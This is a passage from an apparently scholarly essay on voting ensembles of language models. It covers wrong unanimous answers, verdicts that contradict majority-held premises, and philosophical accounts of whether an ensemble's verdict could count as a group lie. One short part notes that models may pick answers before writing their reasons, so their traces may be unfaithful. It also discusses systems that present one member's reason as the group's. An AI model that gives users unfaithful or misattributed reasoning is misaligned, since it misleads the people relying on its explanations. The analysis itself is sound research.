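On MedQA, 100 of the 746 unanimous answers were wrong. Wang and colleagues expected samples that shared a misconception to invent different justifications, whereas samples that knew the answer would cite the same mechanism. To test this, they extracted the concluding claim from each of the eight rationales. A second model then estimated the probability *e*ᵢⱼ that claim *i* implies claim *j*. The coherence score is the average, over all pairs of claims, of

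min(*e*ᵢⱼ, *e*ⱼᵢ).

Taking the smaller value means that two claims count as mutually supporting only if each implies the other.

As expected, correct unanimous answers had more coherent rationales than wrong ones, but the difference was small. In a randomly chosen pair of one correct and one wrong unanimous answer, the correct one has the more coherent rationales 58.7% of the time on MedQA and 61.3% on MMLU-Pro medicine, compared with 50% by chance. Rationales for wrong answers therefore often support one another about as well as those for correct answers. The coherence score compares only the concluding claims, so two rationales with incompatible premises and the same last sentence would count as coherent.

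A second test gave the eight samples evidence against their unanimous answer and asked them to reconsider. Across three benchmarks, the majority abandoned 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong answers but only 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones. On MedQA, instructing the samples to challenge the answer, without giving them documents, changed none of the 746 votes, and irrelevant documents changed only 1.0% of the wrong ones, so the content of the evidence mattered. Still, the majority kept roughly three quarters or more of the wrong answers.

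Neither test measures splits, because two rationales that fail to imply each other may both be true, and a doctor might accept both as reasons for the same treatment. The results do show that a unanimous vote is weak evidence of shared, sound reasons. *The Consistency Illusion* reached a similar conclusion about agreement after debate.

### Answers that do not follow from their reasons

Inconsistent members can produce a split even when everyone agrees on the premises. Suppose three members all accept that there was a contract and that it was breached, but each has some chance of writing "not liable" by mistake. If that chance is 5% and the mistakes are independent, the majority verdict will contradict the premises 0.7% of the time. If it is 20%, the figure rises to 10.4%. Estimating how often such splits occur therefore requires reliable data on how often the models concerned contradict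 their own premises.

Few experiments measure how often verdicts and reasons conflict, and the rate they find depends on the form of verdict the researcher asks for. Zhang and colleagues had a separate model check whether a judge's written explanation supported its judgment of whether an answer met a criterion. In seven of eight settings, true-or-false judgments matched their explanations more often than ratings from 0 to 10 did. But the ratings were more stable when the researchers repeated the question, also in seven of eight settings. A panel's judgments can therefore be repeatable without following from its stated reasons.

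Whether a model explains or judges first also affects its votes. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models were more likely to say that an answer met a criterion, whether or not it did, when they judged first. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a mistaken explanation may lead a weaker judge to the wrong judgment. In an ensemble, changing the order could change both the premise majorities and the number of inconsistent members, so split rates from two differently worded experiments might not be comparable.

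The screening results give indirect evidence on whether models' overall decisions often conflict with their own judgments on the criteria. If such conflicts were common, deriving the decisions from those judgments would probably have changed performance noticeably, but Huotala and colleagues found only a slight decline. One possible reason for the decline is that a strict rule excludes a paper after a single mistaken judgment on any criterion, while a model making an overall decision can overlook a minor doubt. A model that did this would be inconsistent in the strict sense but might be more accurate.

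A right answer can also rest on a faulty step. On one medical question, Parulekar and colleagues' system answered correctly and named gastroschisis in its conclusion, although six traces contained the wrong diagnosis, omphalocele, which is a different defect of the abdominal wall. Checking the final answer would not have revealed this error. Because six traces repeated it, a vote on the steps could have presented it to readers as a well-supported reason.

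Broad support is still a modest sign of an explanation's quality. Claude Opus 5.5 compared the best-supported explanation with a random alternative for the same answer and preferred the best-supported one 61% of the time, after adjustment for length. It judged how well each explanation justified the answer and was not told whether the answer was correct.

People can also find the disputed step if they can see the traces. In a test with 18 students, participants correctly identified the main argument and the point where two answers diverged 82% of the time with vote tallies and full traces, 79% with debate transcripts and 82% with Reasoning Consensus graphs. The median time per question was 5.1 minutes with the tallies and traces and 3.4 minutes with the graphs. People can't make this check if a system returns only the winning verdict.

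Unfaithful traces can still be perfectly consistent. If models often choose an answer before writing reasons for it, as Batra and colleagues' debate experiments suggest, a count based on traces may understate how often verdicts conflict with the judgments members would give if asked about each premise separately.

### Do the results apply to the strongest models?

Most of this evidence comes from small open models. Wang and colleagues used models with about 8 billion parameters, and AgentAuditor's experiments used models with 3 to 8 billion. Results differ a lot even within this range. On MedQA, 13.4% of the Qwen model's unanimous answers were wrong, compared with 6.2% for a medical reasoning model of the same size. Counterevidence changed up to 28.3% of a Llama model's correct unanimous answers, about five times the highest rate for Qwen. These percentages may not hold for much stronger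 models.

On a fixed set of questions, stronger members make fewer mistakes, so a better method of counting has fewer to correct. After a debate on grade-school mathematics, AgentAuditor raised accuracy from 75.8% to 79.5% with a small Llama model and from 93.6% to 94.1% with a stronger Qwen model. Splits should also become rarer on easy questions as members improve. But people give stronger models harder questions, so accuracy on each premise may be no higher than before.

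The few results from more capable models suggest that they still disagree about premises. In *Autorubric* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash judged research reports from three AI systems against 931 criteria and agreed on 78.5% of the 2,793 judgments. Agreement was 82.9% for the clearly weakest system and 75.4% for the highest-ranked. On the most important criteria, agreement about the highest-ranked system was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Judges may find it easier to agree that a poor report lacks something than to agree on whether a good one fully meets a demanding criterion.

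The three models on Shaik and colleagues' panel were stronger still, and they too disagreed on many claims. Hossain and colleagues found shared mistakes among three leading models, and such mistakes could keep disagreements from becoming splits. None of these studies recorded both votes, so they don't show whether better models split less often.

Methods such as Reasoning Consensus are hard to apply to the strongest models of late 2026 because they require full reasoning traces, and developers may release only a summary of the reasoning or only the answer. A summary is likely to omit steps that the model treated as minor or obvious, and a reader could not tell these from premises that were never part of its reasoning.

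Asking about the premises directly avoids this obstacle, since any model that can answer the main question can also answer questions about its premises. Researchers could add this test to an existing grading panel. The experts in Shaik and colleagues' study weighted each claim by importance, so an answer could count as acceptable if it makes all the claims with the highest weight. Each judge would vote on those claims and, separately, on whether the answer is acceptable. With 120 questions and three judges, the acceptability votes would add only 360 judgments for each system tested, and the results would give a first split rate for a panel of leading models.

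## What the ensemble believes, and whether its verdict could be a lie

Suppose the three members of an ensemble hold the same opinions as the three judges, so that majorities accept the contract and the breach but the vote goes against liability. The system could give its user this result in three ways:

| Output | What the user reads |
|---|---|
| Bare verdict | The defendant is not liable. |
| Verdict with the majority's premises | The contract was valid and the defendant breached it. The defendant is not liable. |
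| Verdict with one member's rationale | The defendant is not liable, because there was no breach. |

The bare verdict is a single claim, so it cannot contradict itself, but it doesn't show the conflict. Anyone who knows the rule will see that the second output contradicts itself. It would be consistent if it gave the votes as tallies, such as "two of three members found a breach", because tallies report how the members voted rather than what is true of the case. Only the third output gives a valid argument for its verdict, although two of the three members reject the reason it gives. A mixture-of-agents aggregator could write such a text, and a self-consistency system would produce one if it showed a trace from the winning side.

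Whether any of these outputs is insincere depends on what the ensemble believes, if it believes anything.

### Five accounts of group belief

Philosophers disagree about what it takes for a group to believe something, and the table applies five of their accounts to the ensemble. The joint commitment account comes from Margaret Gilbert, and the last one comes from Jennifer Lackey. Lackey's book *The Epistemology of Groups* (2021) also contains an influential definition of group lying.

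| Account | A group believes a claim when | What the ensemble believes |
|---|---|---|
| Simple summative | all or most members believe it | Not liable |
| Premise-based | all or most members believe each premise, and everyone agrees that the claim is true exactly when all the premises are | Liable |
| Joint commitment | the members have openly committed themselves to accepting it together | Neither, unless they agreed to stand by the vote |
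| Coherent agent (List and Pettit) | it belongs to a set of judgments that the group keeps coherent across issues and over time | Neither, unless the ensemble can resolve the conflict |
| Lackey's | a significant share of the members with a say believe it, and their combined reasons are not seriously incoherent | Probably not liable |

The simple summative account, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* traces to Anthony Quinton, treats a group's belief as shorthand for what most of its members believe. On this account, the ensemble believes the verdict, but it also believes there was a contract and a breach, so its beliefs are inconsistent. According to *Logics for modelling collective attitudes*, such a group cannot count as an agent, because even a minimally rational agent does not hold contradictory beliefs at the same time. The inconsistency is not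 a problem for someone who only wants to summarize opinion.

On the premise-based account, which Lackey attributes to Pettit, the ensemble believes the opposite of its verdict. *Believing is said of groups in many ways* (Pettigrew, 2022) supports this account with an example. A hundred testers watch a factory run 100 safety tests on a batch of pencil sharpeners. Each tester believes the batch passed every test but one, and the exception is different for each tester. Nobody believes the batch is safe, yet for each test, 99 of the 100 testers believe the batch passed it. Pettigrew thinks the group believes the batch is safe.

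Hormio (2022), in *Group Lies and the Narrative Constraint*, holds instead that a group cannot believe something unless at least one member believes it or something close to it. If outside rules make a hiring committee appoint someone no member considers the best candidate, the appointment is the committee's decision but does not express a belief that he is the best. Pettigrew attributes such differences to the different purposes for which people ask about group beliefs. With the sharpeners, they want to know about the tests. When they ask whether Russia believed in 1916 that Rasputin was evil, they want to know how common that opinion was, whatever the reasons for it.

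Gilbert set out her account in *Modelling collective belief* (1987). Under this account, as stated in *Joint Commitment and Collective Belief* (2015), people collectively believe something if and only if they are jointly committed to believing it "as a body". Separate samples from a model never communicate, so they cannot make such a commitment. Members of a debate communicate, but each normally defends its own answer and does not agree to accept the group's. Human judges arguably commit themselves to the verdict by joining a court that decides by vote.

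This account makes group belief depend heavily on what the members agree to do. If a developer got the members to agree to stand by the verdict vote, the ensemble would believe "not liable". If they agreed to stand by whatever the premise votes implied, it would believe "liable", although no member's opinion of the case had changed. Lackey's main objection is similar. In an example on the Oxford University Press blog, the directors of a tobacco company all believe that smoking is harmful but jointly accept the official position that it is not. Gilbert's account implies that the company believes the official position and is therefore not lying in its advertising.

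List and Pettit expect a group agent to do more than vote once. List describes two demands that people usually make of individuals and that a group might also have to meet: "conversability", being able to give reasons for one's actions, and "integrity", keeping one's judgments coherent across issues or over time. Suppose a user asks the ensemble on Monday whether there was a valid contract, on Tuesday whether there was a breach, and on Wednesday whether the defendant is liable. The ensemble takes a fresh majority vote each day and answers "yes", "yes" and "no". A coherent agent would have to notice the conflict on Wednesday and either find the defendant liable or withdraw an earlier answer. A system that only counts votes can do neither, so on this view it has no settled belief about liability. If the user asks only for the verdict, the ensemble never contradicts itself, but it still has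 no reason of its own to give.

On Lackey's account, whether the ensemble has a belief about liability depends on what counts as a member's reason. Member 2 accepts the contract and denies the breach, while member 3 does the reverse. If their full views count, these contradict each other, and the ensemble would have no belief about liability. But if only the reasons that lead them to "not liable" count, these are "no breach" and "no contract", which could both be true.

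Pettigrew's earlier blog post, *Believing is said of groups in many ways* (2021), discusses an example of Lackey's that favors this narrower reading. Three directors of a tobacco company agree that smoking is safe if and only if it does not cause lung cancer, emphysema or heart disease. Each believes that it causes exactly one of the three, and each names a different one. All three conclude that smoking is unsafe, although for each disease a majority believes that smoking does not cause it. Lackey says that the company would be lying if it called smoking safe, so she must think that the company believes smoking is unsafe. Her own account gives that result only if it leaves out each director's beliefs about the other two diseases, which conflict with what the other directors believe.

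Pettigrew concludes that people should often stop attributing beliefs to groups, because listeners can't tell which of many meanings the speaker intends. He also allows that a fixed rule can give a group a "corporate" belief even if it has no desires and cannot act. If the rule is that the most common final answer counts as the ensemble's view, the ensemble believes "not liable" in this corporate sense.

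### The argument that the ensemble lies

On Lackey's definition, which Hormio quotes, a group lies if and only if it states something to someone, believes that it is false, and intends to be deceptive about whether it is true. The argument that the bare verdict is a lie has three matching premises:

1. The ensemble asserts that the defendant is not liable.
2. It believes that the defendant is liable, because most of its members accept premises that imply liability.
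3. It intends to deceive the user about liability, or at least to be believed.

Marsili (2023), in *Group Assertions and Group Lies*, argues that a spokesperson asserts something for a group only by stating it explicitly, presenting it as true and committing the group to it, with the authority to do so. That commitment makes the group responsible for giving reasons if someone challenges the claim, and exposes it to criticism or other sanctions if the claim proves false. A program that counts three answers has no authority from the ensemble's members, which may have no information about one another. Nor can anyone sanction the ensemble separately from the company that runs it. If the company sells the system as a source of legal answers, it may itself be asserting the verdict, but then whether the verdict is a lie depends on the company's beliefs rather than the ensemble's.

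The second premise is the weakest, since only the premise-based account supports it. A vote on the verdict produces no group judgment on the contract or the breach, and only member 1 concludes that the defendant is liable. Lackey's tobacco case also counts against the premise, because the company's statement in that case follows from the majority's premises but contradicts what every director concludes. If that statement is a lie, the company believes what its directors conclude, not what follows from the majority's premises. By the same standard, the ensemble's "not liable" is sincere.

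The second premise could fail even if the group's belief depends on its members' views of the premises. In Pettigrew's blog post, each member of a public health committee is 99% sure that smoking does not cause two of three diseases and 93% sure about the third, which differs from member to member. Because the stakes are high, believing a claim requires being more than 95% sure of it. On average, the committee is 97% sure about each disease. If it treats the three risks as independent, its confidence that smoking is safe is 0.97³, or about 91%, which is too low for belief. On the premise-based account, the committee would still believe that smoking is safe.

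The obvious objection to the third premise is that nobody is trying to deceive anyone. Each member may sincerely give its own answer, and the program that counts the answers has no aims regarding the user. A weaker claim, that someone wants the user to believe the verdict, is easier to defend because developers usually do. Hormio's working definition of lying requires only this and a statement that the speaker believes to be untrue. But honest speakers also want to be believed, so with the weaker claim the argument depends on the second premise.

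Marsili does not think a group must intend to deceive in order to lie. In one of his examples, loosely based on the Volkswagen emissions scandal, there is conclusive proof that the directors ordered the cheating. The company keeps denying it because a legal loophole protects the directors as long as the company admits nothing. It does not expect to fool anyone, but Marsili thinks it is still lying. He counts a group's assertion as insincere if the group is more confident that the claim is false than that it is true.

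*Group Assertions and Group Lies* leaves open how to measure a divided group's confidence, and the choice of measure can determine whether its verdict is a lie. Suppose we measure confidence by vote share. One of the three members votes "liable", which gives 33%. Multiplying the shares for the two premises gives 2/3 × 2/3, or 44%. Both figures are below one half, so "not liable" is sincere. In the earlier example of eleven members, eight accept each premise but only five accept both. The direct share for "liable" is 5/11, or 45%, but the product for the premises is 8/11 × 8/11, or 53%, so "not liable" is sincere by the first measure and slightly insincere by the second. Marsili treats sincerity as a matter of degree, so even the second measure would make this a borderline lie at most.

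Hormio argues that a group can lie through a sincere speaker. In 2019 the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency said that climate change was not a top environmental crisis. Hormio considers this a lie by the agency, whatever its head personally believed, because it contradicted years of work by the agency's scientists and nobody gave a coherent reason for the change. An ensemble that had already told its user that there was a contract and a breach would violate the same requirement to explain a change of position if it then answered "not liable" without explanation.

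But Hormio also distinguishes lying from confusion, in which members pull a group in different directions and it has no clear aims. Confusion describes the ensemble better. Hormio tells the two apart partly by whether the group repeats the false claim, but that sign does not work well here. An ensemble that samples the same model again will probably repeat its answer just because the underlying probabilities have not changed.

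The philosopher Liam Kofi Bright doubts that sincerity is the most important distinction. In a 2020 online discussion for the University of Kent's *94th Joint Session of the Mind Association and Aristotelian Society*, he returned to an example from his paper about Lackey's work, in which a group's bad reasoning leads it to conclusions it does not sincerely believe. The trickster Anansi then makes the group believe them. Bright thinks this changes little, because the group's reasoning is as bad as before. On that view, developers should worry about whether a voting method produces bad answers, and need not settle whether the ensemble believes them.

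### Giving a reason that the group does not share

Besides the verdict, the third output states that there was no breach and that this is why the ensemble found the defendant not liable. On the simple summative account, the ensemble is sincere about liability but contradicts its own belief about the breach, since two of its three members think there was one. Yet no member misreported anything. Member 2 sincerely wrote that there was no breach, and the misreport occurs only when the system presents Member 2's reason as the group's.

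It may be misleading without being a lie. In another of Marsili's examples, a company knows that the batteries of its e-cigarettes can explode, and advertises only that the smoke is safe. The statement is true but leads customers to believe the product is safe. Similarly, if a system displays member 2's trace under the verdict and labels it as one member's reasoning, the display contains no false statement about the group, even if the user assumes that the other members agree. Adding "the panel found no breach" would introduce a false statement.

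Even the false statement may not be a lie if the system picks a trace from the winning side without checking whether other members share its reasons. This resembles what philosophers call bullshit, a statement made without concern for whether it is true. Marsili, adapting an example from Lackey, describes an oil company that declares its cleaning chemicals safe without trying to find out whether they are.

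"No breach" is one of the reasons behind the winning votes, but that may not make it the ensemble's reason, and so may not justify the third output. Brown (2022), in *Group Belief for a Reason*, discusses a similar case in which 60 of 100 museum guards believe that a colleague is planning a theft. Twenty of them suspect only Albert, twenty only Bernard and twenty only Cecil. Brown argues that it would be arbitrary to choose one of these suspicions as the group's reason.

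A natural alternative is to combine the guards' reasons, so that the group's reason is that all three are planning thefts. No guard believes this, and only 20 of the 100 suspect any given one of the three. For the ensemble, the combined reason would be that there was neither a contract nor a breach, which no member believes either. Brown thinks a group can believe something for a reason that none of its members has. On that view, the ensemble could have a reason of its own, but this does not make member 2's reason the ensemble's.

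Brown also suggests gathering evidence about a group's reason by asking what would change its belief. If the guards learned that Albert was only planning a surprise party, a belief based on suspicion of Albert should weaken. In the ensemble, convincing evidence of a breach would change member 2's vote and make the verdict "liable", but convincing evidence of a contract would have the same effect by changing member 3's vote. The test therefore gives no ground for reporting one reason and not the other. An accurate explanation would be that one member voted against liability because it found no breach, and another because it found no contract.

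### How later courts treat a divided court

Courts offer a test, because later judges have to decide what an earlier court committed itself to. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* finds that whenever scholars have said the US Supreme Court faced a discursive dilemma, they have attributed to the Court the outcome most justices voted for. That outcome tells the parties who won, but the precedent for later cases is less clear. In *National Mutual v. Tidewater* (1949), five justices upheld a law that let residents of Washington, DC, sue people from other states in federal court, but they disagreed on why. Some later courts followed the votes on the separate issues, and others followed the outcome.

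*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* measures this more systematically by examining cases in which a majority agreed on the outcome and on a general rationale for it, but derived the rationale from different premises. The plurality, the group of justices who announced the decision, relied on one premise, and justices who agreed with the decision but wrote separately relied on another, so each premise had only minority support. This resembles the disjunctive split in the appeal case, where two judges would reverse a conviction on different grounds.

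The researchers found five such cases in an existing catalog of 146 dilemmas from 1946 to 2010. OpenAI's o3 model then searched for more and proposed 24, of which 15 passed a manual check. Together, the two searches produced 16 cases, but two were too recent to be in the citation database, which left 14. For each case, GPT-5 classified later judges' references to the shared rationale and to each premise as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers ignored the neutral references and compared the average scores.

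| Shared rationale compared with | Scored higher | Tied | Scored lower | Median difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality's premise | 9 cases | 2 | 3 | 0.034 |
| Separate opinion's premise | 11 cases | 1 | 2 | 0.030 |

Both differences were small but statistically significant (*p* ≈ 0.04 and 0.01). The shared rationale scored higher than both premises in only seven of the 14 cases, and a joint test of whether it tends to outscore both was inconclusive (*p* = 0.073, or 0.212 if ties count against it).

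The comparison with the plurality is close to a test of the third output, because the plurality's opinion presents one faction's reasons as the court's. Later judges seem to give those reasons slightly less weight than the point on which a majority agreed. The researchers argue that judges would give both equal weight if they saw the Court as an agent with a coherent mind. They conclude, contrary to List and Pettit, that the Court's commitments can be traced to the views of a majority of its members.

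That conclusion is stronger than the data support. There are only fourteen cases, and judges have a legal reason to prefer a point with five votes, whatever they think about group minds. List and Pettit could also reply that a court can be an agent without adopting every reason in its plurality's opinion.

The comparison also does not directly test a court's result against majority-held premises that imply the opposite. In such a dilemma, separate majorities reject each ground for the result, but the researchers did not measure how often later courts treat those rejections as the Court's view. The evidence on that question is the history of cases such as *Tidewater*, in which the outcome bound the parties but later courts disagreed about whether to follow the outcome or the votes on the issues.
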